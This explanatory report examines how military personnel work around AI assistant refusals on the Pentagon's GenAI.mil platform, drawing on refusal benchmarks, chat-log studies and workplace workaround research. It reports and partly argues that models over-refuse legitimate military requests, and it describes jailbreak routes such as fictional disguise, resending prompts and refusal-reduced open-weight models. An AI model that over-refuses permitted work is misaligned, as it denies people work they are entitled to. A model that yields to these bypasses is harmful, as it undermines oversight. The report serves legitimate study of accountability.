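# How Military Personnel Work Around AI Refusals, and What It Does to Accountability and Configuration Control

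## What is an AI refusal, and what counts as a workaround?

An AI refusal is a statement by an AI model that it will not carry out a request, for reasons of safety or policy. The models are large language models, which write replies to requests in ordinary language and underlie assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Their makers train them to decline some requests, including many about weapons, violence or terrorism. Armed forces now use the same models for staff work, much of which concerns these subjects. People whose requests are refused may look for another way to get the job done, called a workaround. A workaround can be harmless, but it can also change which system produced an answer and what record of it survives. It can therefore affect accountability (establishing afterwards who asked for what, and who answers for the result) and configuration control (the procedure by which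 an organisation approves and records changes to a system it runs).

A staff officer preparing a briefing on force protection (keeping one's own people and bases safe from attack) might ask an AI assistant to summarise an enemy group's bomb-making tactics from a stack of reports, and the assistant might refuse. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* that military members often have to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them. The team works for EdgeRunner AI, which builds language models for military use, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. How often models refuse depends heavily on the questions. The highest refusal rate the team reported on a set of questions that veterans wrote for it with likely refusals in mind was 98.2%, while the highest rate listed in *ARMOR 2025* (2026), another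 military benchmark, is 1.7%.

### Where a refusal comes from

The officer's request can fail in four places, and from the desk they may look much alike.

The deepest source of refusals is the model's own safety training. After a model has learned language from a large body of text, its developer trains it further, partly on examples that steer it away from dangerous replies. This training changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Because its effects are mixed in with everything else the model has learned, an administrator cannot simply switch them off, and they remain in any copy of the model on a military server.

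OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the 27 October version (OpenAI, 2025), the model should follow its users and deployers except in certain categories that call for refusal or "safe completion", which is roughly an answer without the dangerous part. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI's instructions outrank those of the developer who builds a product on the model, and the developer's outrank the user's. Developers and users cannot override a small set of hard rules, but their instructions can change a larger set of defaults. OpenAI illustrates the hard rules with a user who asks for help making a bomb. The officer's request to summarise bomb-making tactics uses most of the same words. OpenAI also concedes that its models do not yet fully match the Model Spec, so the officer cannot tell whether a given refusal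 is intended or a training error.

A refusal can also come from the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer gives the model before the user's first message. An assistant told to handle only administrative tasks, for example, would turn the officer away even if the underlying model would have answered. Under OpenAI's ranking, the deployer can change the defaults but not the hard rules, so a system prompt can add almost any refusal but remove only some.

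A runtime filter is software outside the model that checks what goes in or comes out and blocks some of it. The user may then see a stock notice or a blank reply. FitzGerald and colleagues got a noticeable number of blank replies from Anthropic's models and one Nvidia model, and presumed filters had caused them. They counted these separately from refusals because a filter is much easier to change or remove than behaviour trained into a model.

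Finally, the office network may simply not connect to the service. No model ever receives the request.

Strictly speaking, only safety training and the system prompt produce refusals, because the model itself does not decline when a filter or network block stops an exchange. Explaining the purpose of a request might change a trained model's reply, but it won't lift a network block. The developer could fix a problem with the training, the deployer could fix one with the system prompt, and whoever runs the filter or network could fix one there.

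Two other outcomes are easy to confuse with a refusal. One is a deflection, in which the model changes the subject or offers generalities without openly declining. An officer who gets back two paragraphs on the importance of vigilance around roadside bombs has received a deflection. This may be more troublesome than a refusal, since a hurried reader could take it for an answer. The other outcome is that the model declines because it lacks the information. FitzGerald and colleagues rightly put such replies in a separate category, since the remedy is to give the model the reports rather than argue about permission.

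A usage policy is the supplier's written statement of what customers may use the model for. It binds people and organisations by contract or terms of service, and software may or may not enforce it. OpenAI also distinguishes usage policy from model behaviour, describing the Model Spec as covering the model, with usage policies, monitoring and enforcement as further layers of the product. The model may therefore fully answer a request that breaks the policy, or refuse one that the policy plainly permits.

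The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, was about written limits. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and against use in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted access for all purposes it deems lawful. Even if the Pentagon had got all the terms it wanted, the contract alone would not have changed the model's parameters, and our officer might still have met the same refusal. Outsiders can say little about how the written limits relate to the software in practice because, according to the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), the department has released no meaningful information about the guardrails in its contracts.

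### How assistants reach American personnel

The department is the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since President Trump signed an executive order in 2025, although a formal name change requires an act of Congress. Its official AI platform, GenAI.mil, opened on 9 December 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. The War Department (2025) announced it as a service for military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. It is cleared for Impact Level 5, the department's category for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified.

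Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, wrote to the workforce that he expected every member to log in and build the tool into their work immediately. Such an instruction plausibly adds to the pressure on someone whose assistant has just refused, though this is an inference that no published study tests.

On 31 August 2026, two more assistants were added to the platform, OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government, both at Impact Level 5. The Department of War describes ChatGPT Mil as a tool for document-heavy unclassified work such as planning, policy, logistics and administration. A force-protection briefing would fit that description well enough if its source reports are unclassified.

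The platform passed one million unique users within two months of opening, according to the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. By the end of August 2026 it had 1.7 million, in a workforce of about three million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. The official tallies up to that summer appear to count everyone who had ever used the platform. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gives a weekly count from late September and attributes it to a top defence official. If both counts are right, use grew very fast in the weeks after ChatGPT and Grok arrived. Neither count shows how many of those users met a refusal.

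Classified work runs on other networks, which have their own supplier agreements. In May 2026 eight companies, among them OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Nvidia, agreed to deploy their technology at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which cover classified data up to top secret. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) adds that it was unclear at the time how many already had full authorisation. Until then Claude had been the only model from GenAI.mil's original group of suppliers in the department's classified workflows. A senior official quoted in Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) said that by September the department had moved about 90% of its classified systems from Anthropic's models to other suppliers'. The same officer may therefore have three assistants on one network and a different selection on another, and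 there is no reason to expect them all to refuse the same requests.

If Gemini refuses, the officer can put the question to Grok on the same platform. This is ordinary use, not a workaround, because the department offers the models side by side. Lopez, writing for the department's news service, presents the choice as a chance to get a second and third opinion.

### Four kinds of workaround

A workaround is an informal way of getting a task done after an approved tool has refused or hindered it. The table lists four, starting with the one closest to the approved system.

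| Workaround | Model | Platform and log | Purpose stated in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewording the request | Same | Same | True, and fuller than before |
| Role-play or other disguise | Same | Same | False or hidden |
| Moving to an unapproved tool | Usually different | Someone else's | Up to the user |
| Running an open-weight or refusal-reduced model | Different, and open to alteration | The user's own, if any | Up to the user |

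In the mildest case, the officer writes again and explains that the summary is for troops who will have to recognise and avoid the devices. This changes the request but no part of the approved system. The new request is probably better, since an assistant given the audience and purpose can leave out what the audience does not need. This is arguably just competent use of the tool, but it belongs on the list because it is the first thing people can do after a refusal, and because there is no sharp line between it and the next item.

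To disguise a request, the officer presents it as something else, such as a scene for a thriller. Nothing technical changes here either, since the approved model still produces the answer on the approved platform, behind the same filter. But any log now makes the officer appear to be writing a thriller, and the model has written its answer for a thriller's readers rather than for a unit about to go on patrol.

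Moving to an unapproved tool reverses this. The officer can be frank about the purpose, and may even be using a model closely related to an approved one, since ChatGPT Mil is a custom version of a commercial product. But everything around the model changes, including the system prompt, the filter, where the data ends up and which organisation holds the record. Any sensitive text that the officer pastes in leaves the department's control. AI tools or features that people use for official work without the organisation's approval are usually called shadow AI.

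One case in the public record comes close to an example, but it did not involve a refusal. An unnamed US official told Vincent that they paid for Claude privately and could do as much at home in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil lacked features, such as the ability to build agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) or to use the assistant inside an inbox. The quoted remarks do not show whether any official material went through the private account.

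The workaround furthest from the officer's original set-up is running a model on their own machine, where only the task stays the same. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. A refusal-reduced model has been trained or altered to refuse less than the version it came from. The supplier's filter is gone, there is no log unless the officer creates one, and the model may contain a stranger's changes that nobody in the department has examined.

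Open weights do not guarantee fewer refusals, so an officer who downloads an open model to get around a refusal may be refused again. In tests by FitzGerald and colleagues, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b refused nearly every question on the veterans' list, while DeepSeek R1, also open-weight, answered more of them than any other general-purpose model.

### Where rewording ends and jailbreaking begins

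A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises or reframes a request so that a model answers what it was trained to decline. FitzGerald and colleagues use the word more broadly, for techniques ranging from disguised prompts to retraining the model. The narrower sense is more useful here because it separates disguised prompts, which leave the approved system unchanged, from retraining, which alters it.

Honest rewording differs from a jailbreak because it gives the model true context instead of hiding the purpose. The case for treating it as legitimate is that, as OpenAI notes, an assistant has only the current conversation to go on and rarely knows the user's full situation or intent. The officer's first request, a bare line about bomb-making, could have come from anyone. Adding the briefing, the audience and the reason supplies what was missing, and if the model then answers, its safety training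 has arguably worked as intended. A fictional frame, by contrast, gets an answer by giving the model worse information about the request.

A jailbreak therefore need not involve a bad aim. The officer's purpose is legitimate throughout, but a false cover story is still a jailbreak. It is also impossible to distinguish a jailbreak from honest context by the text of a prompt alone. "I am preparing a force-protection briefing" is honest context from our officer and a jailbreak from a bomb-maker, and the model cannot check who is writing. The department can find out whether its own officer had a briefing to give, as long as the prompt is saved somewhere it can read.

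An officer who removes every hint of purpose from a request has said nothing false but has hidden something. Under the definition above, this is a jailbreak, though a less clear case than an invented story. A workable rule of thumb is whether the officer would be content for a commander to read the prompt as an account of what the work was for.

### Why an approved model that refuses less is not a workaround

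A workaround is informal by definition, so a model does not become one just because it refuses less. Udinmwen (2026), in *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*, reported that the department had sought such a system from OpenAI, in contract language whose meaning is disputed. A senior official also told CNBC, in remarks relayed by DefenseScoop, that the department has brought open-source suppliers into its classified agreements. Suppose the department tests a model with reduced refusals, formally accepts the risk of running it and records the approved version as the baseline for judging later changes. An officer who then asks that model about bomb-making tactics is using an approved tool for its approved purpose. Someone could still object that fielding a model that refuses so little is unwise, but identifiable officials made that decision and can be asked to defend it.

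If the officer puts the same file on a personal laptop, the model has the same parameters and tends to give the same answers to the same prompt under the same settings. This is still a workaround, because nobody with the authority to accept the risk has done so, and the officer may be the only person who knows the model is in use.

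## How often do AI models refuse legitimate military requests?

No one has published a figure for how often the assistants on GenAI.mil refuse requests. The available evidence comes from researchers' tests of models on military questions and from a study of a student cyber competition, not from an armed force using AI in its work.

### The veterans' questions

The highest refusal rates come from a study FitzGerald and colleagues published in February 2026. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions without help from AI. They aimed for questions that service members would really ask fairly often, but that a current model would probably refuse. The team tested 31 public models and three military models on these questions.

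To score each reply, a program first searched it for words and phrases common in refusals, such as "i can't" and "my guidelines". If it found one, another language model judged whether the reply was a refusal, a deflection, an admission of ignorance or an answer. The team also tried using the judging model alone, but the content of the replies often triggered that model's own safety training, and it marked many full answers as refusals.

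The table shows selected results as percentages of the veterans' questions. Where a row adds up to less than 100, the difference is due to rounding or to replies that the model lacked the information.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 58.1 | 41.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
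| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4 | 54.6 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 16.6 | 83.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.7 | 69.7 | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 97.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Only three of the 31 public models answered more than half of the questions. Refusal rates also clustered by developer. OpenAI's six models refused 87% to 97% of the questions, and Google's three Gemini models refused 55% to 60%. If the versions on GenAI.mil behaved like the public ones, an officer whose question ChatGPT refused would have a fair chance of getting an answer from Gemini.

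Counting blank replies separately matters most for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had the second-lowest refusal rate of any public model but answered fewer than half of the questions, because nearly a fifth of its replies were blank or evasive. A filter presumably caused the blank replies. Without it, the model might answer up to 59% of the questions, or it might refuse some of the ones the filter had blocked.

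Settings also affect how often a model refuses. Grok 4.1 Fast refused twice as often with reasoning on, when it worked through the question in writing before replying. According to Lopez, Grok for Government offers automatic, fast and expert modes. Two officers asking the same question in different modes could conceivably get different results, one an answer and the other a refusal, though this extrapolates from the public version of Grok.

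The scoring has some weaknesses. Only replies containing at least one of the listed words went to the judge, so a deflection that used none of them would have counted as an answer. Such cases should be rare because the list is broad (it includes "safe" and "never"). Three judge models agreed with one another at least 98.6% of the time, but they could all be making the same mistakes, and the team left a systematic check against human labels for later. A reply scored as "answered" may also be wrong.

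### Questions chosen to provoke refusals

A more basic problem with estimating a field rate is that the veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse. GPT-5.2's 95.2% is a share of those questions, not of the requests service members make in an ordinary week. FitzGerald and colleagues maintain that every question is legitimate and typical of what service members commonly ask. The veterans are well placed to judge legitimacy, but the paper offers no usage data to show that the questions are common, and the team has not released the questions publicly.

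The team also used AI to build two larger sets of questions. For one, three models wrote variations on the veterans' questions, and the team kept the best 1,500. All 34 models tested refused the variations less often than the originals. GPT-5.2's refusal rate dropped to 80.5%, Gemini 3 Flash's to 33.0% and DeepSeek R1's to 8.9%. The 34 models ranked in roughly the same order on both sets, with a correlation above 0.9 between the two. A plausible explanation for the lower rates is that the three models toned the questions down.

 

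The other set has 1,047 questions and is the only one the team has released. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote the questions, which cover 62 categories, from nuclear strategy to personnel management. FitzGerald and colleagues say they wanted legitimate questions that a model would probably consider unsafe. But according to their appendix, they prompted the model to write requests that "clearly seek disallowed assistance", and gave classified details as an example. They later filtered out requests for illegal activities, and they concede that many of the remaining questions are unrealistic or unanswerable. A refusal on this set may therefore be the right response, so GPT-5.2's 89.7% refusal rate is weak evidence that it refuses too much.

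EdgeRunner's commercial interest deserves some weight, but the company also reported its own models' refusals. EdgeRunner 20B refused 96.7% of the veterans' questions, and EdgeRunner Medium refused 33.8%, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5. A version of the 20B model that the team altered to refuse less still refused 29.0% and lost some accuracy on other tasks. The company's interest is more apparent in the paper's recommendation that developers build military models from the ground up without the safety training that causes these refusals.

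The team also tested the public models, either through commercial services or on its own hardware, and military versions may behave differently. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed that their Pentagon work would be exempt from the guardrails that apply to ordinary users. The department was then using all three companies' models in unclassified settings. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (February 2026) describes a custom product with safeguards in both the model and the platform, "supporting all lawful uses".

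Neither source explains what changed in the software. If "guardrails" meant usage terms and runtime filters, the refusals trained into the model would remain, and ChatGPT Mil might refuse about as often as GPT-5.2 did. If OpenAI retrained the model, the public results could greatly overstate how often ChatGPT Mil refuses. The senior official who spoke to Axios called it unworkable for Claude to block certain applications unexpectedly, which suggests the department takes the problem seriously, but the article gives no instance of such a block.

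### Other military tests find far fewer refusals

*ARMOR 2025* tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics rules. GPT-5 Mini refused none of them, compared with 94.7% of the veterans' questions. DeepSeek R1 refused seven (1.3%), compared with 25.8% of the veterans' questions. Much of the gap is due to the test's design, because the researchers reviewed the questions by hand to keep violence out and a multiple-choice answer reveals very little information. Some models still refused questions about weapons control, apparently because of terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent".

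Mild subject matter can't be the whole explanation, though. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) gave nine models 136 tactical scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed, and asked for a course of action. The scenarios involve lethal force, yet GPT-5.4 Pro refused only 18.4% of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 8.1%. Llama 4 Maverick refused 5.1% of the scenarios but 52.5% of the veterans' questions. Perhaps a planning exercise with unnamed countries looks more like a war game than a request for dangerous knowledge, but neither paper tests this.

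Refusals in *WARBENCH* also varied by region. The three closed commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any of the 13 scenarios from post-Soviet Eurasia. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to company policies about politically sensitive conflicts. That is plausible, but the scenarios named no countries, so the models must have recognised the conflict from other details or reacted to something else in the text. If the pattern holds in actual use, how often officers encounter refusals may depend on the region they cover.

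All of these tests used models from early 2026 or before, and there is less evidence on models from late 2026. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports on tests of commercial models by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. About half of the models identified military targets as soon as they were asked, and almost all did so when told it was for a game. These figures are shares of models, not of requests, so they do not give a refusal rate. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept (2026) asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. Both results suggest that commercial models still refuse some targeting requests, but neither involved a version built for the military.

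### Refusals in a cyber defence competition

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, tested models on 2,390 prompts that people had typed during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate defensive purpose, and the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

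The 12.2% figure is closer to the refusal rate in the field than anything from the veterans' list, because nobody selected these prompts to provoke refusals. It is probably somewhat too high even for this competition. The team detected refusals by matching phrases, and in a sample of 200 replies, phrase matching flagged 50% as refusals while human readers found 35%. Cyber defenders also discuss attacks far more than a military logistics office does, so the rate may be lower there. Within the competition, the rate ranged from zero for analysing logs to 34.3% for analysing malware and 43.8% for system hardening (tightening a computer's settings against attack). All three models date from 2024.

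In the study's best-known result, models refused 30.5% of prompts containing any of 11 words the team listed as security-sensitive, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell", and 11.2% of prompts without them, a ratio of 2.72. Campbell and colleagues call the neutral prompts semantically equivalent, but they compared prompts that happened to contain the words with all the rest. A request about payloads may differ from a request about firewall settings in more than its wording. The appendix describes a test that removes the offensive terms from refused prompts, but the instructions it prints remove statements of authorisation and keep the terms. The ratio is therefore a correlation and does not establish that changing a word would change the reply.

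The team also trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse, scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier using the listed words and authorisation phrases scored 0.572, while one using a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to react to how closely a request as a whole resembles a harmful one, so replacing "bomb" with "device" may make little difference.

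### When users say they are authorised

The competition data cast doubt on whether honest rewording works. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation, with phrases such as "I'm on the blue team", and 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers had these statements removed from the refused prompts, leaving only the technical request, the group's refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

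One student asked Llama for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train "cyber athletes" for a competition try-out. Llama refused, but it answered in full when the prompt was reworded to mention a cybersecurity challenge and improving "our skills". The program would have done the same thing in both cases.

Campbell and colleagues suggest that a claim of authority may mark a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to distrust such claims because attackers make them too.

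The evidence is weaker than the headline percentages suggest. The published rates imply that only a little over a hundred prompts mentioned authorisation. The most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both a listed word and a mention of authorisation, is consistent with a group of about ten prompts. Students may also have mentioned their authority mainly when they were asking for something that sounded bad. The rewriting test addresses that objection, but the team describes rewriting only the prompts that a model had refused. The refusal rate was therefore almost certain to fall, because a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Running the original wording again would have shown how much of the drop was chance, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

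The software also counted phrases as slight as "our network" and "competition" as signs of authorisation, while our officer's fuller explanation gives the model much more information. The study supports the claim that a brief assertion of authority did not help with these 2024 models, but it leaves open whether a proper explanation of the task would.

If the effect is real, it gives users an incentive to hide their purpose. An officer who explains the purpose of a request and is refused again may find that deleting the explanation works. The officer may then start to leave the purpose out routinely, and a reviewer reading the log would not see why the requests were made.

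### From a test score to a weekly count

A low overall refusal rate can still produce many refusals on a platform as large as GenAI.mil. If, for illustration, 2% of requests resembled the veterans' questions, and the models refused half of those and nothing else, they would refuse 1% of all requests. Fortune (2026) reported 1.7 million users at the start of September. If each user made five requests a week, the models would refuse 85,000 of 8.5 million weekly requests.

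Five requests per user per week may be too high an assumption. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts by late May, about 24 weeks after the launch. That is roughly two prompts per user per week, though many of those users had joined partway through. At two requests a week, the illustration yields 34,000 refusals.

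The other two inputs are guesses, and they matter more. The next table keeps the 8.5 million weekly requests and varies both.

| Requests that resemble the veterans' questions | Models refuse 10% of them | Models refuse 50% | Models refuse 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 1,700 | 8,500 | 16,150 |
| 2% | 17,000 | 85,000 | 161,500 |
| 10% | 85,000 | 425,000 | 807,500 |

The estimates in the table differ by a factor of almost 500, and public evidence cannot narrow that range much. The tasks that OpenAI lists for its GenAI.mil product, such as summarising policy documents, drafting contracting material and preparing compliance checklists, make the upper rows more likely. If the suppliers did loosen their models for the department, the left-hand column is the most likely.

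An average also wouldn't show which users get the refusals. Spread evenly, 85,000 a week comes to one refusal per user every 20 weeks, which most people would ignore. But a contracting clerk may never get one, while an analyst who studies roadside bombs would get more than one a week on the same assumptions if half of the analyst's requests resembled the veterans' questions. The pressure to find a workaround would then fall mostly on the people who handle the most sensitive subjects.

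## What do people do when a tool refuses or obstructs them?

Most people who keep talking to a chatbot after a refusal ask for the same thing again. This finding comes from logs of civilians using public chatbots, since nobody has published a comparable study of military users. Older research on nurses and soldiers helps fill the gap because they also had to get work done when a device or rule obstructed them.

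### Retrying, escalating and leaving

It is hard to measure whether refusals drive people away, because people who send risky requests tend to leave early whatever the reply. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, addressed this by using the randomness in how language models choose their words. In one case, ten conversations opened with an identical request for a cartoon episode, and a version of GPT-4 Turbo refused nine of them and complied with the tenth. Comparing what users did after near-identical prompts, some refused and some answered, largely separates the effect of the refusal from the effect of the request.

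Kireyev used logs from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, to check whether each user sent another message after the first reply. Thirteen samples, each covering one model on one set of logs, were large enough for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal lowered the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect. The drop also depended on who was asking; with GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample chosen for risky prompts.

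An AI judge sorted 2,651 messages from users who continued after a refusal and 1,987 from users who had received an answer.

| Next message | After a refusal | After an answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats, rewords or refines the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Tries a jailbreak or other pressure | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Changes the subject | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complains without retrying | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanks, small talk or other | 4.3% | 1.9% |

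The first row is high in both columns because people naturally refine their requests after useful answers as well as after refusals. The second row is more informative because jailbreaks and similar pressure, such as manipulation and threats, were three times as common after a refusal. Some users sent an empty message, which made the model try again. In a spot check, the model often then produced what it had just refused.

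Some people who leave a conversation after a refusal try the same request again in a new one. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, linked similar story requests in WildChat across separate conversations. Among sensitive requests, 17% of the prompts that followed a refusal were the same text sent again within two hours, compared with 8% after other replies. For the average user, about 36% of these resends got past the refusal. Users who tried both ways succeeded 28% of the time in a new conversation and 7% of the time in the old one, perhaps because the earlier refusal no longer influenced the model. Kireyev's method would count someone who resent the prompt in a new conversation as having left, so the drop of 3 to 17 points probably overstates how many people gave up.

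Deshmukh and colleagues also found that in 83.1% of the chains of edits that contained a jailbreak, the first one was in the opening prompt. They conclude that users usually plan to jailbreak from the start rather than turning to it in reaction to a refusal.

That conclusion may be too strong. The researchers grouped prompts into chains by shared wording in roughly the first 300 words, so a user who put a long cover story in front of a refused request would appear to start a new chain.

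Both studies describe people using free public services, often for fun, and 43.5% of the story prompts were sexually explicit or similar. Staff writing briefings may be less persistent, or more persistent if a deadline is close. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined the same two collections and found that users mostly gave feedback on poor answers, not on refusals. If staff behave similarly, weak answers and missing features may push more of them off an approved platform than refusals do. The official who told Vincent about privately paying for Claude complained of these shortcomings.

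### Blunt and gentle refusals

In an early study of denied requests by Wester and colleagues (2024), about 105 participants rated their reactions. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) adapted three kinds of refusal from that study for a larger experiment, *Let Them Down Easy!*. They gave 480 Americans a series of requests, asked them to imagine a harmless or malicious motive for each, and collected 3,840 ratings of scripted replies. Participants rated flat refusals lowest, including on whether they would use the system again. They rated refusals that gave a reason or offered a safer topic somewhat higher. Partial answers were the highest-rated refusals and lowered ratings less than half as much as flat refusals did.

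This result is less encouraging for military staff work than it looks. The partial answers were deflections, deliberately vague and with no acknowledgement that anything was being withheld. Participants also did not need the replies for their work. An officer who needs to know how a device is triggered might prefer the vague reply and still be worse off with it.

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar objection from interviews with six people who used chatbots for mental health support. One experienced user had come to prefer blunt refusals because she could tell when they were happening, and described the softer kind as camouflage. Others were angry about a refusal at first but came to accept it, and one switched from ChatGPT to Gemini because of a refusal. Six interviews can't show how common these reactions are.

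The chat logs provide a little evidence about behaviour rather than opinion. With one version of GPT-4 Turbo, Kireyev found that shorter refusals cut continued use by 16.6 points and longer ones by 9.6. The margins of error overlap, so the difference between the two may be due to chance.

### Why people work around rules

Research on computer security at work offers an explanation for workarounds other than carelessness. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham described a "compliance budget", in which employees weigh the effort a rule demands against the benefit they can see, and will put up with only so much of that effort. On this view, an officer who has already dealt with a slow login and two compulsory forms may have no patience left to reword a prompt that the AI has refused.

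A refusal also hinders the officer immediately, while its benefit is that some bomb-maker elsewhere didn't get help. The officer can't see that benefit, and it has nothing to do with the officer's request.

Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse added the idea of "shadow security", in which staff who cannot follow a rule build their own version of it. Our officer might remove unit names and locations from the reports before pasting them into a private chatbot. This is a sincere attempt to protect the information, and it may work, but nobody responsible for security has checked it, and the officer may not realise that the remaining dates and tactics could still identify the unit.

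### Nurses and barcode checks

Hospitals are a well-studied case. In many of them, nurses must scan the barcodes on a drug's package and the patient's wristband before giving the drug, so that a computer can confirm the right patient, drug, dose, route and time. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* reports that Koppel and colleagues (2008) documented 15 types of workaround to this check and 31 causes. For example, nurses attached patients' barcodes to computer carts, or scanned several patients' drugs in advance and then carried them around.

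If the patient's barcode is also on the cart, the nurse can scan it there instead of on the patient's wrist. The computer finds a match and records a correct check, although nobody has confirmed who is in the bed. If the nurse scans in advance, the checks do take place, but the nurse could still give one patient's drugs to another afterward. Both records make the care look better than it was.

Much of the trouble comes from the equipment and working conditions. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* lists missing or unusable barcodes, inflexible software, poor maintenance and interruptions on the ward. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings* describes nurses who didn't check wristbands because it took too long. It also describes a study in which nurses avoided reporting errors by redefining what an error was.

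The list of 15 types of workaround doesn't show how often nurses used them, which has to be measured by observation. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* used disguised observation in four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016 and recorded whether each drug administration involved at least one workaround. There is no equivalent study of AI in armed forces. Logs alone would not be enough, because they don't distinguish a scan of the barcode on the cart from any other scan, or a prompt with a false cover story from any other prompt.

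### False compliance in the US Army

A 2002 study at the US Army War College found that headquarters required company commanders to complete 297 days of training when they had only 256 days available. In *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015), both War College professors and retired Army officers, examined how officers handled such impossible demands. They held discussions with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders.

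*Lying to Ourselves* found that officers met some requirements and falsely reported meeting others. They could seldom realistically admit that a unit had fallen short. Over time, many became "ethically numb" and treated a signature as a way to get through the bureaucracy. The false reports went beyond training. A promotion board noticed that raters had recorded sergeants as taller than they were, to bring their weight within the Army's limits. The portion republished as *Lying to Ourselves, Part Three* gives another example, in which a shipping container of surplus Oakleys was written off.

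The wider pattern came to light because two researchers, Wong and Gerras, asked about it. Official reviews had come close to uncovering it. In 2012 the Army's inspector general examined 16 locations and found none where companies could complete all their mandatory training and administrative tasks before deployment. That should have prompted questions about what those companies had been reporting. Wong and Gerras describe untruthfulness as "surprisingly common", but a rate cannot be estimated from discussions of this kind, and officers with a grievance may have been the most forthcoming.

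Wong and Gerras recommended fewer requirements and more honesty about missing them, with leaders accepting reports of 85% compliance in some areas. The Army later trimmed its demands, though it is hard to know how much their work influenced this. The U.S. Army's *Army Directive 2018-07* (2018) made clear that soldiers did not have to complete an online travel-risk assessment before going on leave. In 2025 the Army cut its list of mandatory training from 27 items to 16, according to Military Times' *Army slashes mandatory training requirements with regulation update* (2025). Task & Purpose points out that the Army had also tried to cut mandatory training in 2017 and 2018, which suggests that keeping such lists short is harder than cutting them.

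### The hidden satellite dish on USS Manchester

The Navy restricts internet access at sea to save bandwidth for operations and to protect ships from cyberattack. Navy Times' *How Navy chiefs conspired to get themselves illegal warship Wi-Fi* (2024) draws on the Navy's investigation to describe how chiefs on USS Manchester got around the restriction. In March 2023 Grisel Marrero, the ship's senior enlisted leader, and a fellow chief petty officer began setting up their own network. They paid $2,800 for a Starlink satellite kit, had the dish installed on an outside deck before the ship sailed for the western Pacific, and called the network "STINKY". Chiefs paid $62.50 a month or a single fee of $375. KPBS's *'Heinous and egregious conduct' among one ship's chiefs in illegal Wi-Fi scheme* (2024) reports that all the chiefs knew about the network and all but two used it and helped pay for it.

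Junior sailors soon noticed the network on their phones. Marrero denied it existed, renamed it to look like a wireless printer, and removed a note about it from the captain's suggestion box. The captain and her deputies searched the inside of the ship three times without finding the equipment. During one search the "printer" appeared on their own devices, but they did not investigate it. In July the captain assured the crew there was no secret network.

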